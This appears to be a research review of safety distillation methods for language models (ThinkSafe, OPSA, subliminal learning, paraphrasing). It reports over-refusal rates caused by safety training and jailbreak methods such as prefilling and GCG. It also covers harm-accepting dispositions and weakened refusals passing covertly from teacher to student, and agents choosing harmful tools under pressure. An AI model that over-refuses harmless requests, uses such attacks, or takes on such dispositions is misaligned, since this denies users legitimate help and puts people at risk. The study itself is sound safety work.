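A student can write safe answers and still learn little from training on them. The guard accepted 87% of what R1-Distill-1.5B wrote in response to harmful prompts. After training on those responses, the model still answered 74% of StrongReject requests harmfully, down from 82%. Full training on STAR-1 brought the same model down to about 7%. Nobody has tested whether the difference comes from the lighter training or from STAR-1's policy-based reasoning teaching the student something it couldn't have written itself.

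ThinkSafe can nevertheless teach a student to make decisions it rarely made before, because the developer tells the student that a prompt is harmful, so it doesn't have to work this out while writing the data. In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B refused 9.47% of requests for political manipulation before training and 84.75% afterwards. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes how to teach more detailed rules by giving a copy of the student a written policy and training the student to match that copy.

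However, the refusals spread well beyond politics. After training only on refusals of political requests, Qwen3-8B also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2%. In other runs, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless examples to the training data. XSTest refusals were at 15.2% when other models had written the answers to these examples, and at 5.2% when the student had written them. They also added pairs of similar requests, though someone still had to decide which request in each pair called for a refusal and which was acceptable. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

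The same problem would be worse in the disk-space run, because nobody can tell from the request whether deletion is safe. If the developer tells the student that deleting these files is dangerous and that it should ask first, the student, like the informed rewriter, has no need to open the note. A guard would accept its question. Trained on many such runs, the student would probably learn to ask before every deletion, even in the many cases where the archives are disposable. Lee and colleagues say they have not tested agents that use tools.

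The general rule suggested earlier, to look for a backup before deleting anything, would work better, but only if the developer thinks of it. A good teacher might open the note without being told to. In ThinkSafe, the student can learn this from the teacher only if a person notices it in the teacher's run and writes it into the instruction.

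## Correcting the student at the tokens where it decides

ThinkSafe's refusals are in the student's own words, but the developer collects them once and trains on that fixed text. Fu and colleagues argue that fixed text teaches the safety decision poorly even when the student wrote it. Their method, OPSA (May 2026), has the student write a new answer to each request and corrects that answer token by token. It beat ThinkSafe on overall safety for all five models they trained. In a similar comparison by Lee and colleagues on one small model, the fixed dataset did almost as well in a twelfth of the time.

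### Where the model decides to refuse

Fu and colleagues measured the gap between a model and its safety-prompted copy on Qwen3-0.6B's answers to 500 harmful prompts, half of them plain and half adversarial. The gap peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. To see whether position alone explained the gap, they took tokens that appeared at least 15 times and subtracted the average gap at the positions where each token occurred. A large gap remained for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for signs of a formatted answer, such as "Title" and the asterisks that begin bold text.

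ThinkSafe training narrowed the gap on several of the opening words but less on the formatting, and the gap stayed large throughout the response. OPSA training brought the student closer to the copy on both counts. This is partly by construction, because OPSA trains the student to close this gap.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence that the decision comes early by cutting the student's answers short during similar training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B handled 54.4% of harmful requests safely. Training on only the first 32 tokens of each answer raised this to 80.3%, and allowing up to 4,096 tokens raised it to 83.5%. The best fixed limit was 512 tokens, at 85.1%.

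Longer answers can hurt because the copy has to continue from whatever the student has written. Liu and colleagues measure this with a "teacher rescue rate". The student writes the first part of an answer, the safety-prompted copy finishes it, and a guard judges the result. The more the student has written, the less often the copy can make the answer safe. So they started with a limit of 128 tokens and raised it to 1,024 once the copy could rescue at least 75% of answers at that length, which brought safety to 86.1%.

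They also trained on one class of token at a time. Training on tokens where the copy turned from doing the task to examining it (from "make" to "check", for example) raised safety to 89.3%, although answers averaged fewer than one such token. Training on only function words and punctuation raised it to 75.6%. The decision is concentrated in a few tokens, but a student can apparently learn much of it from tokens that seem unrelated to safety.

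### How OPSA corrects the student

1. The student receives a prompt with no added instruction and writes an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original student reads the same prompt with an instruction in front. At each point in the student's answer, it assigns probabilities to the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.
4. The student writes new answers, so the training text keeps up with its changes.

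For harmful prompts, the instruction says that the only allowed action is to refuse. For harmless ones, it tells the copy to answer helpfully and not to refuse. With $c$ as the instruction, $p_\theta$ as the student and $p_{\bar\theta}$ as the copy, the loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

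In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction.

OPSA weights all positions equally, as SFT does, but a position contributes nothing if the student and the copy already agree there. As a result, less of the training signal comes from tokens that don't affect the student's decision.

At any given point in a text, SFT on self-written data gives roughly the same correction as OPSA, but with a lot of noise from the wording. In the earlier KL example, the student gave "ask" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gave it 0.6. Matching the teacher's probabilities gives a gradient of $0.1-0.6=-0.5$ on the score for "ask", which raises it. In text sampled from that teacher, "ask" appears 60% of the time, which gives SFT a gradient of −0.9, and another token appears 40% of the time, which gives +0.1. The average is also −0.5. Where student and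 teacher both split their probability evenly between two synonyms, SFT pushes towards whichever one was sampled, and these pushes cancel over many examples.

The larger difference is that OPSA trains the student on its own answers. Because these often begin with "Sure", the training covers what to do after the student has already written that word, which a fixed refusal never does.

This would help less in the disk-space run. If the student deletes the archives in its second step, no later correction can restore them. The copy could still favour another token at the delete command, but only if its instruction included looking for a backup first. Fu and colleagues tested single requests, without tools.

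### Choosing the instruction

OPSA needs an instruction that changes the copy's behaviour. Fu and colleagues select one by its teacher flip rate, which requires no training. For $n$ harmful prompts $x_i$, with $f$ as the frozen model's answer,

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\text{ is unsafe and } f(c,x_i)\text{ is safe}\bigr]$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely. An instruction that makes 45 of those answers safe has a flip rate of 45%, and one that fixes 6 has a rate of 6%. The rate is a share of all 100 prompts, so the highest possible rate for this model is 60%.

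GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions that varied in strength, length and framing. Fu and colleagues used one that calls for only a brief refusal and forbids offering a safer version or discussing the topic academically. The copy therefore supplies the decision to refuse but is discouraged from giving reasons.

To test the measure, they trained three models with three of the instructions, using 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. Each cell gives results for the weakest, middle and strongest instruction.

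| Student | Flip rate (%) | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | Harmless requests refused on WildBenign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11 / 71 / 78 | 73 / 11 / 5 | 0.3 / 24.8 / 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19 / 58 / 66 | 42 / 16 / 9 | 0.0 / 8.8 / 19.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9 / 35 / 54 | 76 / 40 / 35 | 4.1 / 16.6 / 16.5 |

Harmfulness fell as the flip rate rose in every model, a perfect rank correlation. But three instructions have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect correlation for one model in six. The three models also shared the same instructions, so they aren't independent tests. Most of the improvement came between the weakest instruction, a single sentence, and the two that spell out what the model must not do. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the difference between those two is smaller than the variation between runs. The results show that a weak instruction teaches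 little, but not that the flip rate predicts which of two strong instructions works better.

Over-refusal rose clearly from the weakest instruction to the other two in Fu and colleagues' own figures (last column), although they say it did not rise with the flip rate. The flip rate can't detect over-refusal because it uses only harmful prompts, so an instruction that made the copy refuse everything would get the highest possible score.

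### Results against fixed self-written data

Fu and colleagues' main comparison is between OPSA and their own reproduction of ThinkSafe, both trained on prompts from SafeChain with all the weights updated. Their composite safety score is 100 minus the average of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. Each cell gives ThinkSafe's result, then OPSA's.

| Student | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Composite safety | Reasoning |
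|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 82.7 / 88.2 | 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 89.9 / 92.9 | 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 96.1 / 96.4 | 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 69.2 / 78.1 | 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 90.8 / 93.1 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

The largest gains in composite safety were 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. OPSA still led on these two models when Fu and colleagues used only a tenth of the data.

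WildBenign, a benchmark of harmless requests, accounts for 3.4 points of OPSA's 5.49-point lead on Qwen3-0.6B and 3.7 points of its 8.85-point lead on R1-Distill-1.5B. On these requests, the two methods differed in their instructions as well as in whether the text was fixed. OPSA's copy was instructed not to refuse harmless requests, while ThinkSafe's student answered them with no instruction. Some of OPSA's lead may come from that instruction, although Qwen3-1.7B still refused 20.8% of WildBenign requests after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

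Fu and colleagues also tested four kinds of jailbreak on 159 harmful tasks. OPSA helped most against prefilling, in which the attacker starts the model's reasoning with a phrase like "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user". On R1-Distill-1.5B, prefilling succeeded 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA, and on the two larger Qwen3 models it never succeeded after OPSA. A student that has practised recovering from its own bad openings might well recover from ones an attacker writes. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

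A model that resists prefilling can still be vulnerable to other attacks on the opening of its response. Liu and colleagues used GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes the model begin by complying. On 100 prompts, Qwen3-4B resisted 88% of these attacks after ThinkSafe but only 63% after OPSA.

### ThinkSafe's own comparison

Lee and colleagues compared fixed data with two online methods on Qwen3-0.6B. The first, GRPO, used a reward based mainly on the guard's estimate that the whole answer was safe. The second, on-policy self-distillation, works like OPSA but uses ThinkSafe's refusal instruction. They also tried adding a KL term to ThinkSafe, which trains the student on harmless prompts to match the frozen model's full probability distribution at each token of the stored answer, instead of just the stored token. In the table, a lower safety score is better.

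| Method | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

On-policy training improved safety by less than a point over training on the fixed data. The KL variant did better than both without having the student generate new answers during training. It kept the fixed text but removed the sampling noise on harmless prompts, so some of the gain from on-policy methods may come from their fuller training targets.

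The two papers set up the comparison differently:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | A small LoRA add-on | All |
| Instruction for harmful prompts | The prompt is harmful; refuse | Refuse, with a list of forbidden alternatives |
| Instruction for harmless prompts | None | Answer helpfully; don't refuse |
| Direction of KL | Student to copy | Average of both directions |

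The choice of which weights to train seems to matter most. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 40.4% of HarmBench requests in Lee and colleagues' tests, which used lighter training, and 7.6% in Fu and colleagues', which used full training. That difference is about ten times the one between ThinkSafe and OPSA on the same benchmark. Full training also seems to have reduced reasoning ability more. The model's MATH-500 score fell by about one point in the first study and 13 in the second, though Fu and colleagues also cut answers off at a much shorter length. OPSA therefore recovers part of a loss that lighter training may largely avoid.

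The two papers' results differ less than they appear to if we count only the four safety benchmarks that both use. On-policy training improved the average on those benchmarks by 0.8 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment and by 2.7 points in Fu and colleagues'. Both gains are small, and neither team varied the setup enough to show why one is larger.

Liu and colleagues reran the methods on three models, using the official code and settings for ThinkSafe and OPSA. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model handled safely, then the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

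| Student | ThinkSafe | On-policy self-distillation | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5 / 2.6 | 83.5 / 6.8 | 88.7 / 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0 / 2.8 | 94.2 / 4.0 | 96.7 / 6.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 70.4 / 4.2 | 75.6 / 5.4 | 93.4 / 12.6 |

OPSA was the safest of the three methods on every model, but it also refused harmless requests most often. The three methods' average reasoning scores were within 1.5 points of each other. The rerun used each method's official settings, which differ, so OPSA's lead could come from its stricter instruction or from full fine-tuning as much as from on-policy text. None of these papers reports a fair test, which would train one model on fixed and on-policy answers with the same instructions, the same weights and the same full-probability targets.

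### Over-cautious copies and the direction of KL

Researchers disagree about which direction of KL to use. Forward KL (from copy to student) penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the copy, while reverse KL (from student to copy) penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the copy. *PolicyAlign* uses reverse KL, on the grounds that ruling out unsafe behaviour matters more than covering every acceptable answer. Liu and colleagues got their best results for both safety and reasoning with forward KL. Fu and colleagues found that the choice changed Qwen3-0.6B's composite score by less than a point.

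In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that reverse KL can worsen the influence of an over-cautious copy. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, to match a copy that had written safety principles in its prompt. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 64.5% of the time for safety, but only 25% of the time for helpfulness. When asked about training elephants for circuses, the original model described the methods and why people condemn them, while the trained model said it couldn't help. The copy's answers had already become shorter and more cautious, and reverse KL pushed the student further in that direction.

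Their remedy is to train the copy first, on two kinds of answers. Some are the original model's own answers, with the safety principles added to the prompt. The others are safe answers by stronger models, which judges filter and the original model then rewrites. With this copy as the teacher, the student won 77.8% of comparisons for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. When the copy was trained without the original model's own answers, the student stayed about as safe but scored eight points lower on a visual mathematics test. Because the judges filter the answers before the rewrite, they can't catch a decision that the rewrite loses.

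### Learning from a separate teacher

OPSA's copy can only teach decisions that an instruction can elicit from the student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers included safety material in its initial training. The student writes the answers and SafeLM supplies the target probabilities, so the student can learn from another model's decisions without copying its text.

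They then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on school mathematics to see whether its safety would last. The student's rate of harmful answers rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had received only ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48.2% on tests of general ability, compared with 27.4% for its teacher.

Shang and colleagues found that training on text the student had written worked better than training on text the teacher had written. However, they used reverse KL for the student's text and forward KL for the teacher's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

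## Whether rewriting removes the teacher's dispositions

A teacher's answers can change how a student behaves in situations the answers don't cover. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) had two versions of one teacher correctly answer the same science questions, one that tended to accept a risk of harming people and one that tended to avoid it. Students trained on either version's answers shifted towards that version's choices, even when the answers were paraphrased first.

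A disposition of this kind is separate from decision content. The disk-space agent's question to the user appears in the text, but nobody reading a correct physics solution could tell whether its writer would put people at risk to meet a deadline. Rewriting might remove traces of the disposition along with the teacher's wording. That would help if the teacher were careless, but the student would lose a good influence if the teacher were careful.

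### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. They also showed that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, known as a steering vector. They estimate it by averaging over prompts $x$:

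$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity and $s$ is the system prompt. Adding the vector to an ordinary model makes it behave more as if it had the instruction. A student trained on the teacher's numbers develops a closely aligned vector, and undoing the student's shift in that direction removes more than half of the new preference. Blank and colleagues report that a steering vector also explains the effect in code and paraphrased text.

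Part of the effect of a trait's vector on a model's output is specific to that model, so a student with different internals has trouble learning it. When Blank and colleagues gave an OLMo model its own vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. This would explain why subliminal learning works mainly between copies of one model. In practice, though, a student and its teacher often come from different model families.

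Weakened refusals can also pass between copies. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusals by shifting its internal activity, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained the original model on those answers. If $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's rates of harmful answers, the share of the damage that reaches the student is

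$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{normal}}}$$

With the strongest shift, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher's rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher, so $\tau$ was 54/88, or 0.61. With Llama-2, the student's rate was still 5% when the teacher's was 45%, and $\tau$ reached only 0.32. The test used 100 harmful requests and had no control that shifted the teacher in a random direction, so some of the damage may come from disrupting the teacher at all rather than from weakening its refusals.

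### Two teachers with the same correct answers

Tang and Yen tested whether a disposition can pass between different models through ordinary training data. They used 22 short scenarios to make a harm-avoiding teacher and a harm-accepting teacher, both from Qwen3-32B. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The first teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the second learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

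They measured the result with ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. For example, a delivery company's AI can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model takes the safe option. It was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting version and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding one. All three complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate, so a refusal test would not have distinguished them.

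The teachers then answered 16,364 science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept the about 6,900 questions that every version had answered correctly and trained three students from other model lines on one teacher's answers at a time. The table gives the students' harm avoidance as a percentage and the gap between the last two kinds of student in percentage points.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
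|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of the difference carried over to the Qwen and Granite students. Repeat runs with two other random seeds gave somewhat smaller gaps: 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. Scores on new science questions did not differ significantly between students of the two teachers.

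In the delivery scenario, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly on the grounds that leading companies already accepted the risk. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher listed nearly the same benefits and drawbacks but kept the slower routes.

Training made the harm-avoiding students more cautious even in control scenarios where only property was at stake. Granite took the practical option in these scenarios 94.7% of the time before training and 81.7% afterwards. The students' refusals on HarmBench and a second set of harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers' dispositions.

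Even the original teacher's answers made all three students more cautious, Granite by more than 20 points. A developer who collects correct science answers from an ordinary model may therefore unintentionally change how the student weighs harm to people.

The effect depends on the teacher, for reasons Tang and Yen did not isolate. They built a second pair of teachers from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the two differed by 26.8 points. The gap between the two teachers' students was 13.6 points for Qwen, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite.

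The training method may matter too. Tang and Yen trained every student with LoRA. In Blank and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, subliminal learning appeared with LoRA but not when training updated all the weights.

A student can also pick up a teacher's disposition when it writes all the text itself, if the teacher still scores that text. Tang and Yen had Qwen and Granite write their own answers while a teacher only assigned probabilities to the tokens, much as the informed copy does in OPSA. Harm avoidance was 7.4 points lower for Qwen with the harm-accepting teacher than with the harm-avoiding one, and 9.1 points lower for Granite.

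### The tokens where the teachers differ

To find where the signal lies, Tang and Yen compared the two teachers token by token. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, had traced subliminal learning to divergence tokens, which made up about 5% to 18% of their data. If teacher $A$ wrote the text $y$ and $B$ is the other teacher, position $t$ holds a divergence token when

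$$\arg\max_v p_A(v\mid x,y_{<t})=y_t\neq\arg\max_v p_B(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Only about 2% of tokens in the science answers were the most likely choice for the teacher that wrote them but not for the other teacher. This share may be lower than for lists of numbers because a worked solution leaves less freedom in the choice of tokens.

Tang and Yen then left these tokens out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of tokens chosen at random from the rest.

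| Tokens left out | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Granite's gap of 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary runs, so the reduction is convincing. Qwen's gap of 19.6 points is within the range of its ordinary runs, so its reduction could be noise. A significant gap remained in both students.

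Most of the frequent divergence tokens were function words, punctuation and formatting. None of the 40 most frequent for either teacher referred to harm or safety. But the words whose divergence rates differed most between the teachers included "spread", "how", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding teacher. Nearly all of these, or close variants, appear in the sentences that Tang and Yen used to train the corresponding teacher. For instance, the harm-accepting teacher learned to "round the risk down", and the harm-avoiding teacher learned to "hold" a change.

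The teachers' science answers may therefore contain some of the vocabulary from their training. That would help explain how a disposition crossed from Qwen3-32B to Granite even though Blank and colleagues' account predicts weak transfer between different models. Any model that reads the text can detect a preference for certain words, and a paraphraser can easily leave those words in place.

### What paraphrasing changed

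For the rewriting test, Tang and Yen told each of the three untrained students to paraphrase the answers of all three Qwen3-32B teachers faithfully and in its own words, leaving the final-answer line unchanged. They again kept only questions for which all three versions were still correct, then trained every student on every rewriter's text.

In all nine pairings of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The gap varied widely, as the table shows for two of the rewriters.

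| Student | Answers not rewritten | Rewritten by Ministral | Rewritten by Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.2 | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

Qwen's paraphrases left the Granite student with a gap of 22.2 points, almost as large as without rewriting.

The paraphrases stayed close to the originals. Tang and Yen found that more than 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in Qwen's paraphrases. Between 63% and 66% were again divergence tokens, compared with 6% to 12% of words from random positions where the teachers had agreed. For other occurrences of the same words, the figure was 38% for the harm-accepting teacher and 55% for the harm-avoiding one. Particular words therefore seem to carry much of the signal. A freer rewrite, like SDFT's, might keep fewer of them, but Tang and Yen did not test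 one.

Rewriting also changed how cautious the students were overall. To isolate this effect, the next table uses only the original teacher's answers and shows the percentage-point change in harm avoidance from the untrained student.

| Student | Answers not rewritten | Rewritten by Ministral | Rewritten by Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.3 | −14.5 | +18.6 |
| Ministral-8B | +11.1 | −2.4 | +17.8 |
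| Granite-4.1-8B | +20.6 | +13.1 | +20.9 |

For the Qwen student, the choice between Ministral and Granite as rewriter made a difference of 33 points, more than the 27.7 points between the two specially trained teachers. A developer who carefully picks a safe teacher and then paraphrases its answers with the cheapest model could lose more from the choice of rewriter than they gained from the choice of teacher.

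Ministral was the least cautious of the three models before training, and its paraphrases made every student less cautious than the unrewritten answers did. That suggests the rewriter's disposition entered the text. But Granite was also less cautious than Qwen before training, and its paraphrases still made Qwen more cautious, so students don't simply move towards the rewriter's level. The rewriters may also have changed the length or layout of the reasoning, which could matter because the students reasoned step by step before choosing.

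### When the student paraphrases for itself

In most of the rewriting methods described so far, the student does the rewriting. Two cells in the gap table show this case, Ministral trained on Ministral's paraphrases and Granite on Granite's, and both gaps are much smaller than without rewriting. Granite's figures, again given as changes from the untrained model, are less reassuring than the smaller gaps, which could suggest that a student's own words nearly cancel the teacher's influence.

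| Teacher | Answers not rewritten | Granite's own paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +20.6 | +20.9 |
| Harm-accepting | +4.0 | +8.7 |
| Harm-avoiding | +27.4 | +16.0 |

Training on the original teacher's answers moved Granite's harm avoidance by about 21 points whether or not Granite had paraphrased them first, so paraphrasing did not help preserve its earlier behaviour.

Rewriting shrank the gap in caution between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers' students by 16.2 points, mostly because the harm-avoiding teacher lost influence. Its student went from 6.9 points more cautious than the original teacher's student to 4.9 points less cautious. The harm-accepting teacher's student went from 16.6 points less cautious to 12.2 points less. Granite's paraphrasing therefore removed the benefit of the harm-avoiding teacher but kept most of the harm from the harm-accepting one. A developer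 who rewrites a careful teacher's demonstrations to make them easier to learn would want to keep the benefit and remove the harm.

This pattern comes from one student and one run for each teacher. Changing the seed moved harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points in some of the unrewritten runs, so the small differences from the original teacher could be chance. The fall in the gap to 7.3 points is less likely to be chance, since the gap was at least 16.7 points in Granite's ordinary runs.

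Granite's paraphrases still contained the signal, since they produced a gap of 26.5 points in Qwen and 14.2 in Ministral. Learning from its own phrasing made Granite less responsive to the difference between the teachers, but Tang and Yen do not investigate why.

Ministral's results were closer to what one might expect from the SDFT experiments, where training on self-written text helped Llama-2-chat keep its refusals. After Ministral trained on its own paraphrases of the teacher's answers, its harm avoidance was within 2.4 points of its original level, whichever teacher had written the answers. It still gained 6 to 8 points on new science questions. But Ministral originally avoided harm in only 14% of scenarios, and training on its paraphrases kept it near that low rate, while a careful teacher's unaltered answers would have raised it by 20 points.

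### Paraphrases by a model that loves dolphins

Tang and Yen adapted their paraphrasing instruction from an earlier experiment in which the rewriter, not the original author, had the unusual disposition. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They fine-tuned the same model, without that prompt, on 10,000 of the paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases written with no system prompt.

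They filtered the paraphrases heavily to keep the meaning fixed. One judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they discarded those scoring 0.95 or below out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean" or "swim" for dolphins. A second judge rejected only about 2% of a sample of the remaining paraphrases.

Training on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points over the comparison model. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls. Blank and colleagues found that traits also passed unevenly through number sequences. They could largely predict which ones would pass, because traits that a steering vector failed to produce in a model also failed to pass to its students.

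Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that disparaged dolphins, such as one calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins rose almost as much, by 18.1 points. Its preference for eagles rose by 12.8 points when the text disparaged eagles. The judges missed a few paraphrases that softened the criticism, including one that turned "brutal predators" into "fierce hunters", but these made up about 0.3% of the accepted dolphin sentences the researchers checked.

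The insults had little effect on the student even without a hidden preference to counter them, so this result is only weak evidence that a hidden preference can override a stated one. When a model with no special prompt paraphrased the same insults, the student's preference for dolphins was 34.4% after training on the result, compared with 31.8% before. The task was to reword sentences, and the student seems to have learned nothing from their content. Demonstrations that teach a student how to respond to a request might be more effective against a hidden disposition.

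Like GPT-4.1 nano, a student that rewrites its teacher's demonstrations learns from text it wrote itself. If it has no special prompt, any traces in the wording are its own, and training on them is likely to reinforce its existing habits or leave them unchanged. A careless student could therefore paraphrase the demonstrations perfectly without gaining any of the teacher's underlying caution, and comparing the meaning of the two versions would not reveal the problem.

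The developer's rewriting prompt could introduce a new disposition. If it tells the student to sound confident and efficient, the student might keep some of that attitude after training, even if the attitude never changed the meaning of a sentence. ThinkSafe uses this effect deliberately, since the developer removes the instruction to refuse and hopes its influence remains. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model and only animal preferences, so it is unknown whether an attitude to risk would pass through faithful paraphrases as easily.

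### Preference training and mixed teachers

If rewriting doesn't remove an unwanted disposition, a developer might try to train it away later. Tang and Yen tested this by applying direct preference optimisation (DPO) to students of the original and harm-accepting teachers. DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One version used 5,000 pairs about safety in general, and the other used 5,000 pairs in the style of ManagerBench. The table gives harm avoidance as a percentage.

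| Student | Teacher | Before DPO | General pairs | ManagerBench-style pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Both versions made every student more cautious, but the harm-accepting teacher's students remained less cautious than the others. For Qwen, the difference between the two teachers' students hardly changed. For Granite, it fell by more than half, and the harm-accepting teacher's student became more cautious than the original teacher's student had been before DPO. With the general pairs, Granite also accepted a loss of property for the sake of its goal less often, in 75% of control scenarios instead of 93%.

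After ordinary SFT on 5,000 safety responses, harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and they gave harmful answers to at least 60% of HarmBench requests. The SFT used the same prompts as the general DPO pairs, so prompts about safety do not guarantee a safer student.

An easier remedy is to mix teachers from the start. When Tang and Yen replaced a quarter of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, Qwen's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3%, as much as general DPO had achieved. With half the answers replaced, Qwen was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on the original teacher. Granite needed three quarters replaced to reach that point. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from several teachers or paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes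 a related method for when a minority of a task's datasets carry a hidden trait. The method uses consensus decoding to keep the trait out of the output, but doesn't prevent a student from learning it.

Mixing demonstrations from several teachers may also dilute a good disposition, such as a careful teacher's caution, if that teacher supplies a small part of a large dataset.

### Choosing tools under pressure

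In ManagerBench, the model chooses between two written options. Tang and Yen also tried PropensityBench, where an agent's approved tool keeps failing while the pressure to finish increases. A second tool would complete the task, but the scenario describes its use as harmful. This tool has an alarming name in half the tests, such as one about forcing privilege escalation, and an innocent name for the same action in the other half. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent called any tool, then the share of those in which it used the harmful tool.

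| Student | Teacher | Any tool call | Harmful tool, alarming name | Harmful tool, innocent name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 17.2 | 25.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 37.4 | 30.6 | 46.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 99.9 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 99.9 | 74.7 | 86.4 |
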